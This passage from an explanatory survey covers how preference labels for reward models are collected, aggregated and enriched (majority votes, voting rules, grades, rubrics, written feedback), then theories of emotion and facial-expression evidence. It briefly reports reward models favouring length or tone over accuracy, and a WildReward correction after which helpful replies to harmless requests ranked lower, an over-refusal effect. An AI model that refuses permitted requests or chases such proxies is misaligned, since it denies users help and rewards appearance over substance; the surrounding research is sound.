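The original loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which uses only the winner of each comparison, did much worse here. On MultiPref it scored 0.549 and predicted the preferred reply only 53.3 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the additional labels and not just from predicting a spread.

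Zhang and colleagues used the grade-predicting model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI model judges chatbot replies. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with the request and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying reply every time. A developer whose policy is to refuse such requests would lose points for a choice that people disagree about.

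### Majority labels

Most developers who collect several labels for a pair keep only the majority's choice. The best argument for this is that raters make mistakes. If each rater independently picks the better reply 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent. Results from Zhang and colleagues give this argument some support. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels predicted individual raters' choices slightly better than models trained on every label (66.3 versus 64.8 percent on MultiPref, and 68.3 versus 67.8 percent on HelpSteer2). Among models that predict grades, those trained on every label did better. With 500 test pairs, all of these differences are too small to show which method is better.

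Majority labels can also correct the Borda count's ranking. Halpern and colleagues explain that taking majorities before fitting makes the reward model follow the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example with values of 10, 3 and 2, reply a, which has the highest average, beats both of the others and so ranks first.

But voting removes errors only if there is a right answer and most raters tend to find it. If each rater has a 40 percent chance of spotting a medical error, a majority of five spots it only 32 percent of the time. In the router example, neither group is mistaken, and voting gives a 60–40 split the same label as a unanimous choice, so training no longer favors a reward gap of 0.41 over a larger one.

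A chatbot can't both comply with a request and refuse it, so somebody has to decide on one policy. That need is also used to argue for majority labels, but the decision doesn't have to come before training or follow the majority. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to refuse whenever any user thinks it should. Applying that rule requires the minority's labels, which a majority vote discards. Keeping those labels takes almost no effort once raters have supplied them, yet both datasets originally came out with only merged labels, and the public version of HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

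Sometimes users don't all need the same policy. A chatbot that knows which users are technical could give them A and everyone else B, for an average value of 1.0. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop an algorithm that does this for groups chosen in advance, which may overlap. The algorithm needs only one comparison per user and asymptotically achieves the distortion bound $D$ in every group at once, whereas Nash learning guarantees that bound only for the population as a whole.

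They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person and evaluating it on held-out ratings. The algorithm's average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee may be a favorable case. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the original bound when group membership doesn't help predict what people like. Personalization also can't settle disputes about whether a chatbot should help with a request that might harm someone else.

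### Choosing the voting rule

A developer who must merge raters' preferences into one score can still choose how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as a rule that favors broadly acceptable replies and ranks polarizing ones lower. Critics object that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) emphasizes that Borda-like training can fail to pick a reply that beats every other one head to head, as happened with reply a.

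*Differential Voting* (2026) provides loss functions that follow other rules. One approximates the Copeland rule, and another approximates the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices. These losses let a developer change the rule without collecting different labels. But every rule that uses only pairwise choices has the limitation shown in the router example, where A wins under Borda, Copeland and Kemeny.

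Real reward models also can't give every reply its own score, which weakens the link to any voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are weighted sums of a reply's features. Even if every rater prefers one reply to another, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank the two in the opposite order. The proof uses two nearly identical replies. Comparisons among other replies determine the weights, which can then give a higher score to the reply that every rater rejected.

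*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a richer set of features, the apparent solution, can expose a different problem. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer the first of three replies to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Matching each result requires a reward gap of $\log 2$, so the three gaps around the circle would have to add up to $3 \log 2$, but they add up to 0 for any set of rewards. The best fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

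A reward model with cruder features might not distinguish two of these replies, which would hide the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss has two parts. One shrinks as features become richer, because the model can distinguish more replies, and the other tends to grow as more cycles become visible. In experiments that included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A large reward model's poor fit can therefore be a sign of real disagreement, in which case a larger network won't improve it.

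*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each rater a personal reward model, built as a weighted mixture of a few shared ones, and only then merges the resulting rankings with an explicit voting rule. In the router example, this would preserve the two groups' opposite preferences. A developer could then see which raters are worse off when A is chosen and ask them how much it matters to them. The approach requires enough labels from each rater to estimate the weights, and a record of who supplied each label.

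## Recording the reasons for a judgment

Raters who give a pair of replies the same label may have different reasons, and those reasons matter when the reward model scores a new reply. If the rater in the chest-pain example chose reply A for its warning, a long, kind reply with the same warning should also score well, but if she chose A because it was short, the long reply should score badly.

### Features that go with winning

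Suppose every rater chooses the more accurate of two replies, and the more accurate reply is also longer in 80 percent of pairs. A reward model that scores only length would predict 80 percent of the labels correctly. Counting words is much easier than checking facts, so the model may well learn to score length before it learns to score accuracy.

To see when more data would help, let a reply's reward be $w_a a + w_l l$, where $a$ measures its accuracy and $l$ its length. The Bradley–Terry probability for a pair then depends only on

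$$w_a\,\Delta a + w_l\,\Delta l,$$

where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta l$ are the differences between the two replies. If $\Delta a = \Delta l$ in every pair, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. A model that puts a weight of 2 on accuracy and 0 on length fits exactly as well as one that does the reverse. The two models part ways on a new pair in which the longer reply is wrong. With differences of one unit, the model that counts accuracy gives the accurate reply an 88 percent chance of winning, and the model that counts length gives it 12 percent. Training pairs in which the shorter reply is the accurate one would settle the matter, provided that the reward model can recognize accuracy at all.

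Longer AI replies tend to receive higher ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much various qualities of AI replies mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies from 1 to 100. They were not asked about length, but among replies to the same prompt, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the strongest association of any feature in the analysis. Phrases expressing caution had almost no association with ratings. People also tended to perceive longer replies as more factual, so the higher ratings may reflect the information in a long reply or just the impression that length creates.

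### What reward models learn from choices

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured which features a reward model favors after training on pairwise choices. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 Turbo mark the replies in its 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are what the dataset is supposed to teach. A reward model might pick up the other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, by accident. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward when the prompt and the other features stay the same.

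They compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One learned from three other datasets, and the other from those three plus HH-RLHF.

| Feature | Points added, without HH-RLHF | Points added, with HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Training mostly had the intended effect. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.09 gives a harmless reply an 89 percent chance of beating an otherwise equal harmful one, up from 30 percent. But an eloquent reply still has a 69 percent chance of beating a plain one. The regression can't show whether the raters valued eloquence itself or something that accompanied it.

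The model trained on HH-RLHF scored the reply that humans had rejected above the one they chose in 26 percent of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", a term that may overstate the problem. Matching 74 percent of human choices could be close to the best that such labels allow, since InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about equally often. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two replies as equally helpful and harmless in 73 percent of the pairs. Among the remaining pairs, its judgment matched the human choice in 86 percent of those that both reward models got right and 34 percent of those that both got wrong. Some of the reward model's apparent errors are therefore probably due to doubtful labels, although the language models may also share a bias.

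Revel and colleagues also changed the tone directly by having another language model reword 1 percent of the pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell to 71 percent. The odds of a new disagreement were 13 percent higher when the chosen reply had become less positive and 12 percent higher when the rejected reply had become more positive. These effects are small, but they are better evidence that tone itself affects the reward than the regression was, because the analysis included only replies whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same.

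A developer can also look for such features in the preference data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that sorts the data by topic and ranks the concepts that the labels favor or penalize within each topic. The method drops any concept whose effect changes direction between two halves of the data. A developer might leave a preference for bluntness alone if it appeared only in medical emergencies, but a preference that appeared on every topic would more likely be a side effect of something else.

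### Scores for separate qualities

The simplest way to record reasons is to ask for several grades instead of one. In NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset, each reply has grades from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On a form with entries for accuracy and warmth, the chest-pain rater could give reply A a 4 and a 0, and reply B a 0 and a 4. The reward model then learns to predict each grade $g_j$ separately, for example by minimizing

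$$\sum_j \big(s_j(x,y) - g_j\big)^2,$$

and a second step combines the predictions $s_j$ into one reward. A developer who later decides that the chatbot is too cold can give warmth more weight without collecting any new labels.

This works only if raters judge the qualities separately. Chen and colleagues point to an old finding in psychology that an overall impression influences ratings of specific qualities. In PRISM, chatbots' average ratings on seven qualities were strongly correlated. The ratings weren't redundant, though. After Chen and colleagues removed what the seven had in common, people who considered a quality important still gave higher scores to chatbots that others had rated well on it.

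Separate grades are also useful for testing reward models. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to read six qualities from a reward model's internal representation of a reply, leaving the reward model unchanged. No model ranked high on all six. The classifier separated harmful from harmless replies 90.9 percent of the time with GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, but only 54.5 percent with the smaller RM-Gemma-2B. On correctness, RM-Gemma-2B was slightly ahead, at 74.5 percent to 72.6 percent. A benchmark that only counts correct pairwise choices would not show this difference. Some of the other scores are less informative, such as the 90.9 percent that several models got on complexity, which a classifier would also get by giving every reply the most common label.

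### Marks on parts of an output

A rater can also mark the passage that caused the judgment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had raters read two long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, highlight what they liked and disliked, tick reasons from a list, and choose the better answer. On average, raters marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

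The same language model then rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time. Each version and the one before it became a preference pair for training, with the newer version as the winner. The two replies in a pair therefore differ mainly in what the rater objected to. In the chest-pain case, reply B would be paired with a copy of itself that includes the warning, so kindness couldn't explain the preference.

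Four human judges compared the trained models on 40 new prompts. The scores use the Elo system from chess, which converts wins and losses into points:

| Preference pairs used in training | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Two original answers, ranked by a rater | 1465 |
| An answer and a version with one passage fixed | 1525 |
| An answer and its final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every successive pair of versions | 1634 |

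A lead of 169 points corresponds to winning about 73 percent of comparisons, but with only 263 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points. The stepwise method produced 1,303 pairs, while ordinary ranking produced 277. When CH-Wang and colleagues cut the stepwise set to 277 pairs, the method still scored 1620. Raters took 455 seconds per pair of answers when they marked passages and reasons, 9 percent longer than the 419 seconds they took just to choose.

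CH-Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on rewrites that the language model made without human marks, so some of the improvement may come from rewriting itself. The raters also showed negligible agreement about which passages to mark. This doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed about the faults, since nobody had asked them to mark every one.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good reply to a particular prompt should contain, so the reasons are on record before anyone grades a reply. Experts or a language model write the criteria, and an AI judge then checks each reply against them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

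$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. They set the weight $w_j$ to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. With these weights, a rubric for the chest-pain prompt might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
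| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions a possible heart attack | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the user's fear | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids suggesting that the user wait | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The main experiment also tried a different way of using the rubric, in which the judge reads all the criteria and then gives the reply one grade from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. For each prompt it wrote 16 answers, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more probable. GPT-4o mini was the judge. In one set of runs, the training prompts came from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. The test used 1,000 other HealthBench prompts:

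| What the judge saw before giving its grade | Test score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric based on the reference answer | 35.9% |

In all five cases the policy received a grade from 1 to 10, so the final label was equally coarse, and only the basis for the grade differed. Much of the improvement came from giving the judge expert knowledge, since a reference answer alone added 7.8 points. Turning that reference into explicit criteria added another 4.2, which is the better estimate of the rubric format's contribution.

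HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which favors models trained on rubrics. But in separate training on science questions, the rubric method also beat plain grades on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7 percent in relative terms. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics fitted to each prompt because it missed what each question required. An AI judge graded every answer in training, so the experiment doesn't show how well human raters would apply the same criteria.

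### Adding the criteria up

The weighted sum brings back part of the problem that separate criteria solve. A reply that only tells the chest-pain user to call an ambulance earns 1.0 for the instruction and 0.9 for not suggesting a wait. A reply that kindly explains that this may be a heart attack, but never mentions an ambulance, earns 0.7 and 0.3 for the kind explanation and 0.9 for not suggesting a wait. Both total 1.9, so the reward doesn't train the policy to prefer the reply that tells the user to call an ambulance.

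Different weights can break this tie. Raising the ambulance criterion's weight to 2.0 would put every reply that meets it above every reply that doesn't. But any set of weights fixes how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Whitfill and Slocum tried to find out how much by asking raters for prices. Gunjal and colleagues chose their weights by hand and call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle. When they removed the importance labels from the rubrics, the test score rose from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. The difference is too small to show that importance is irrelevant, especially as what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9 percent in another table. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the weighted sum as its basic formula for a rubric reward, so the issue extends well beyond one paper.

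Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They treat the criteria as exam questions and estimate the quality $z$ that best explains a reply's whole pattern of passes and failures. The chance of passing criterion $j$ is

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big),$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good replies from bad ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two replies that pass the same number of criteria can now get different rewards. With $a_j$ set to 1 for every criterion, the method separated 83.3 percent of such pairs on a medical dataset and 39.3 percent on a science dataset.

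Across four datasets, a policy trained this way met an average of 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the weighted sum. The method can also pick the most informative criteria to check. With half as many checks, it came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full checking. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, so these differences could be partly due to luck.

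The method assumes that all criteria measure one shared quality. That is reasonable for the steps of a calculation, but a warm tone is poor evidence that a medical reply contains the right warning. The parameter $a_j$ also measures how well a criterion indicates overall quality, which may have little to do with how harmful it is to fail that criterion. A developer who needs the ambulance criterion to take priority still has to specify that explicitly.

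### Written feedback

Raters can explain their judgments most freely in their own words. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes written comments as richer than a score, since they can locate an error or suggest a fix, and easier to collect than a complete corrected answer. The difficulty is converting comments into a form that a training algorithm can use.

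*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tests one solution on generative reward models, which write a critique of two replies before naming the better one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct choices, but with only two options, a model can easily be right for the wrong reason. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure, while the human critique objected to historical errors in the other answer. In the paper's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice with a flawed critique 26 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a specialized seven-billion-parameter model. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where the answer is much harder to guess.

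The experiment used HelpSteer3, which includes critiques by human raters. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracted the main arguments from the human critique and the model's critique and measured their overlap. A wrong choice received a reward of 0. A right choice received 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the overlap was large enough. In a check on 49 critiques, this measure correctly identified sound and flawed critiques 86 percent of the time. When GPT-5 mini judged them without seeing the human critiques, it was right only 49 percent of the time.

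The researchers then trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, each once with the bonus and once on correct choices alone. From about the 70th training step, both models did consistently better on the validation data with the bonus. The bonus is a very coarse label, because it reduces a rater's whole critique to one bit recording whether the arguments overlapped enough, but it was still useful. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained another model to predict the reward for pairs without a critique, and report that this worked about as well as having critiques for all the data.

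*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains the policy on comments without converting them to scores. The policy learns to produce replies that fit a given comment, much as an image generator learns to produce pictures that fit a caption. This keeps the comment's content, but the policy has to learn what each comment implies for its replies.

For datasets that contain only choices, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model such as GPT-4o to infer the likely reasons afterward. The model picks one feature from each of five groups, which are style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. GPT-4o would probably identify correctly that reply A won because of its warning. But it would base that answer on its own medical knowledge, so it would give the same answer for a rater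 who just liked short replies.

Asking raters directly has limits too, because people don't always know what drives their judgments. In PRISM, people who rated a quality as more important gave hardly any extra weight to text features meant to capture it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people think in terms of perceived qualities, such as whether a reply seems factual, and most of the text features matched those perceptions poorly. The reasons people gave for particular choices also reflected perceived qualities more than measurable features. A rater who says a reply "was more informative" may be describing their impression honestly without knowing that the reply's length created it.

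Specific requests were more revealing. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in their other ratings, and people who asked for more detail gave it more weight. This suggests that a form should ask "What would you change?" instead of "What matters to you?" However, the best use of personal information raised accuracy in predicting an individual's choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices raised it by 1.11.

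### User reactions as four grades

Chatbot users write comments all the time without filling in a form. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on such reactions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each follow-up message and sorted it into one of five levels. Peng and colleagues then removed the neutral level, which left four grades:

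| Grade | User's reaction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the reply |
| 2 | Corrects an error |
| 3 | Engages with the reply, for example with a related question |
| 4 | Expresses satisfaction |

In a sample of 10,000 user messages, about 82 percent contained no explicit feedback on the previous reply, 17 percent were negative and only 1 percent were positive. The final dataset has 186,000 graded replies. A user who writes "No, the meeting is on Tuesday" has told the chatbot what was wrong, but the dataset labels that reply only with a 2.

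Peng and colleagues trained the reward model with ordinal regression, partly to avoid assuming that the steps between grades are equal. Their final score brings that assumption back. It is the expected grade,

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3),$$

so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Each step adds at most one point, whether it separates a rejected reply from a flawed one or a good reply from an excellent one.

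The larger version, with eight billion parameters, did well against eight conventional reward models on some benchmarks and less well on others:

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

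WildReward's clearest lead is on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, which test whether a reward model can ignore style and length and pick the factual answer. Peng and colleagues attribute this to users tending to complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. This is plausible, since someone who acts on an answer may discover an error that a paid rater would miss. But WildReward also starts from Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind many of its competitors, which could account for some of the lead.

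The missing reasons did the most damage in safety. A user may reject a reply because it is useless, or because the chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, and both reactions get a 1. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for justified refusals among the negative labels and correct them, which changed only 572 labels, or 0.3 percent of the data. In tests on a smaller version of the model, the corrections raised the share of pairs in which it ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. On harmless requests, however, the share of pairs in which it ranked the helpful reply higher fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent, a drop the paper barely discusses.

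### When finer labels help

More detailed labels don't automatically produce a better reward model. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 5,000 AI-generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the verbs in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score.

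The direct model predicted human ratings of new images better. To see whether this mattered in use, Collins and colleagues had people compare images that the direct model favored with images that a 12-attribute model favored. The direct model's favored images received 25.6 percent of the votes and the attribute model's received 24.9 percent. In the remaining 49.5 percent, people were unsure.

The attribute scores came from AI models, so they may not match people's scores. The attribute model also judged images only from its 12 scores, so it lost whatever they left out. A second experiment removed this uncertainty by defining a good image artificially, with a decision tree that checked whether the image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. When the attribute model learned these three attributes, it beat the direct model. Adding irrelevant attributes made little difference,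 but replacing the three with others made performance drop sharply. Fine-grained labels help when they cover what the judgment depends on, but a developer often doesn't know what that is.

Detail also takes time, and a simple calculation shows how quickly the extra time can cancel the benefit. Suppose a binary label is right 75 percent of the time and both answers are equally likely. The information it carries about the true answer is

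$$1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}.$$

Now suppose a label with four equally likely grades is right half the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three grades. It carries

$$2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}\log_2\tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.21 \text{ bits}.$$

The four-grade label carries only about 10 percent more information, so if it takes 10 percent longer to enter, both formats give the developer the same number of bits per hour. This result depends heavily on the kind of errors raters make. If a wrong grade is always next to the right one, the four-grade label carries about 0.70 bits at the same 50 percent accuracy, and it would be worth using even if it took more than three times as long to enter.

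The figures also describe different quantities, since a binary label might record which of two replies is better, while a four-grade label might record how good one reply is. They measure how much information a label carries, but not how useful that information is.

Rating times vary widely. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking passages added only 9 percent to the rating time, because the raters had to read both answers closely anyway. In the image study, comparing two images overall took 53 seconds on average, while comparing them on eight separate attributes took 186. Judging which image was more distorted took 56 seconds, slightly longer than the overall comparison. Judging which was funnier took only 13 seconds, but people were unsure 98.6 percent of the time.

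Raters' free-form explanations can help a developer choose which attributes to ask about. Before their main study, CH-Wang and colleagues had three people highlight passages in 100 answers and explain each highlight in their own words. The researchers then grouped these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, and used these reasons as checkboxes for later raters.

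## What an emotion label names

A checklist of reasons is useful only if its entries match differences that raters notice. A dataset may label one message "anger" and another "sadness", but researchers disagree about whether these words name kinds of states that exist before anyone labels them or groupings that people make.

The word "anger" could be like "gold" or like "weed". Every atom of gold had 79 protons long before anyone had a word for the metal. Weeds are real plants, but they have little in common except that gardeners don't want them. People can still agree very well about which plants in a flower bed are weeds, so agreement among raters doesn't show which kind of word "anger" is.

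Whether anger exists independently of how people classify it, as gold does, or is a grouping based on human interests, as weeds are, affects what a developer should do when one rater labels a message "anger" and another labels it "sadness". If anger is like gold, at least one rater has missed something, and more raters or better measurements should help. If anger is like a weed, both raters may have understood the message but grouped it differently, and a majority vote shows only which grouping is more common.

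### Four accounts of emotion

The psychologist Paul Ekman developed the best-known version of the view that emotions are natural kinds. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) argues that there are separate emotions which differ in important ways, and that evolution shaped them to deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss. He discusses anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise, and leaves open whether to add others, such as contempt and shame. He treats each basic emotion as a family of related states. The anger family has more than 60 facial expressions, which all share lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips, but vary with what provoked the anger and whether the person is controlling it.

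This account supports a short list of labels. "Annoyed" and "furious" belong to the same family, so the label "anger" keeps the kind of emotion but discards its intensity. Ekman doesn't consider the boundaries between families fuzzy, so most states should have one correct label. However, he sees no reason to expect everyday language to match the families perfectly, and he calls the paper more of a research agenda than a theory.

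Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016) that scientists have been searching the brain for categories they took from folk psychology. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* explains that, in her account, the brain makes sense of sensations from the body and the outside world by using concepts a person has learned from experience and culture. The same pounding heart might become fear before an exam and excitement before a concert. Episodes of one emotion can also differ greatly; for example, a frightened person may run, freeze or attack, which all make different demands on the heart.

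In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020), Azari, Westlin and colleagues, including Barrett, compare an emotion category to a species in Darwin's sense, a population of varied individuals whose average member need not exist. On this view, the label "anger" without context gives little information about what happened in a person's body or what they did next. A label scheme should record the situation and, if possible, the person's own word for the feeling.

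Dimensional accounts replace the list with a few continuous scales, usually valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). In *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis*, Bonard and Cortal (2024) give the example "His voice soothes me", which might score 4 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 out of 5 for arousal. Two such scores can distinguish irritation from rage but can't reliably separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal. According to *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, James Russell acknowledged that his leading two-dimensional model doesn't describe full emotional episodes richly enough. Bonard and Cortal place Russell and Barrett in one broader school because both see feelings as a continuum that people learn to divide into categories.

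Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner draw a more detailed map, which they call a semantic space. In *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), they analyzed people's reports of what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos. The videos reliably produced 27 varieties of emotion, and words such as "amusement" captured the reports better than scales such as valence and arousal. But the categories had no sharp boundaries, and anxiety shaded into fear, fear into horror, and horror into disgust. In a passage quoted in Mad in America's *Researchers Identify 27 Categories of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner stressed that they were not offering a definitive taxonomy.

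Mapping emotions in a semantic space requires a long list of labels and letting raters choose several at once. Cowen (2019), in *Mapping the passions*, imagines one person who sees 55 percent anger and 45 percent sadness in a face, and another who sees 45 percent anger and 55 percent sadness. If each must pick a single word, the dataset records a complete disagreement, although their judgments differ by only ten percentage points.

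Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "They gave my shift away without asking me. Great." The four accounts suggest different labels for this message:

| Account | What "anger" names | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions | One of a few evolved families of states | Anger |
| Constructed emotion | Varied episodes that people categorize alike | The writer's own word, plus the situation |
| Dimensions | Part of the unpleasant, activated region | Pleasantness 1 of 5, arousal 4 of 5 |
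| Semantic space | A region that shades into its neighbors | Anger 0.7, sadness 0.3 |

Appraisal theory focuses on how a person evaluates an event. In Bonard and Cortal's example, Sam sees a mouse in the kitchen as a threat and feels fear, while Maria sees it as an intruder and feels anger. A scheme based on this theory would record whether the lost shift was sudden, who caused it and how much control the writer had. These details could help a chatbot decide what to suggest, whereas the word "anger" alone would not.

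### Facial expressions

Ekman considers facial expressions the strongest evidence for distinguishing one emotion from another. If he is right, people who feel angry should make the predicted face fairly often, and much more often than people who don't.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, conducted a meta-analysis of studies that measured both the face and the emotion. They concluded that the six classic emotions don't reliably occur together with their predicted expressions. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, report that the meta-analysis covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. They give an average correlation of 0.31 between the predicted expression and the emotion, and say the predicted expression appeared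 in an average of 22% of emotional episodes. The final version of the meta-analysis has nearly the same averages, 0.30 and 23%. The percentage falls to 13% if only complete expressions count.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argues that including more of the available studies would have made it even larger. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but differences in one account for only about 9 percent of the variation in the other, which is too little to label an individual's emotion confidently from the face alone.

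### The actors study

In laboratory studies, researchers often ask untrained people to pose a face for a simple prompt, such as having been insulted, and this may encourage stereotyped expressions. Le Mau and colleagues instead used 604 photographs of professional actors, each responding to a detailed scenario. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. A group of 839 people rated how strongly the scenarios evoked each of 13 emotions, without seeing the photographs, and three experts coded the muscle movements in the actors' faces.

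The researchers then compared each face with the expressions that basic emotion theory predicts for the scenario's main emotion. If the predicted face has $a$ muscle movements, the actor's face has $b$, and they share $k$, the match score is

$$m = \frac{2k}{a+b}.$$

If a predicted face had four movements and an actor's face had six, with two movements in common, the score would be 0.4. Le Mau and colleagues called scores from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and higher ones strong. No emotion had a strong median score. The median was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise. Awe had a median of 0.63, but only two scenarios fell into that category. The other nine emotions had medians below 0.4.

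These cutoffs are open to question. They come from studies in which people choose a word for a face, and 70 percent means that 70 percent of people chose the expected word. A match score of 0.7 measures the overlap between two sets of muscle movements, and there is no obvious reason to use the same cutoff for it. Each emotion also has several predicted expressions, and the main analysis used the median match across them. Under Ekman's account, an angry face needs to match only one member of the anger family, so the best match might be a fairer test, although with enough variants some would match well by chance. Le Mau and colleagues repeated the analysis with many combinations of such choices. The average score across emotions was 0.37, compared with 0.32 in the main analysis, so their overall finding doesn't depend heavily on these choices.

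Scowling is associated with anger but is a poor basis for labeling it. Le Mau and colleagues report that actors scowled about 30 percent of the time when portraying anger, and that about half of all scowls occurred in anger scenarios. Anger was the main emotion in 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21 percent, so seeing a scowl more than doubles the chance that the scenario was about anger. But a rater who labeled scowls, and only scowls, as "anger" would be wrong about half the time and would miss about 70 percent of the anger portrayals.

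Le Mau and colleagues also grouped the scenarios by their emotion ratings, without assuming the 13 categories, and looked for the grouping that best put similar faces together. They found 80 clusters, of which 34 had at least moderately similar faces. Only one of these resembled the predicted expression for a single emotion, fear. The small size of the most consistent clusters weakens this evidence against basic emotions. Ten of the top twelve contained only two to four faces, and groups that small can easily look alike by chance.

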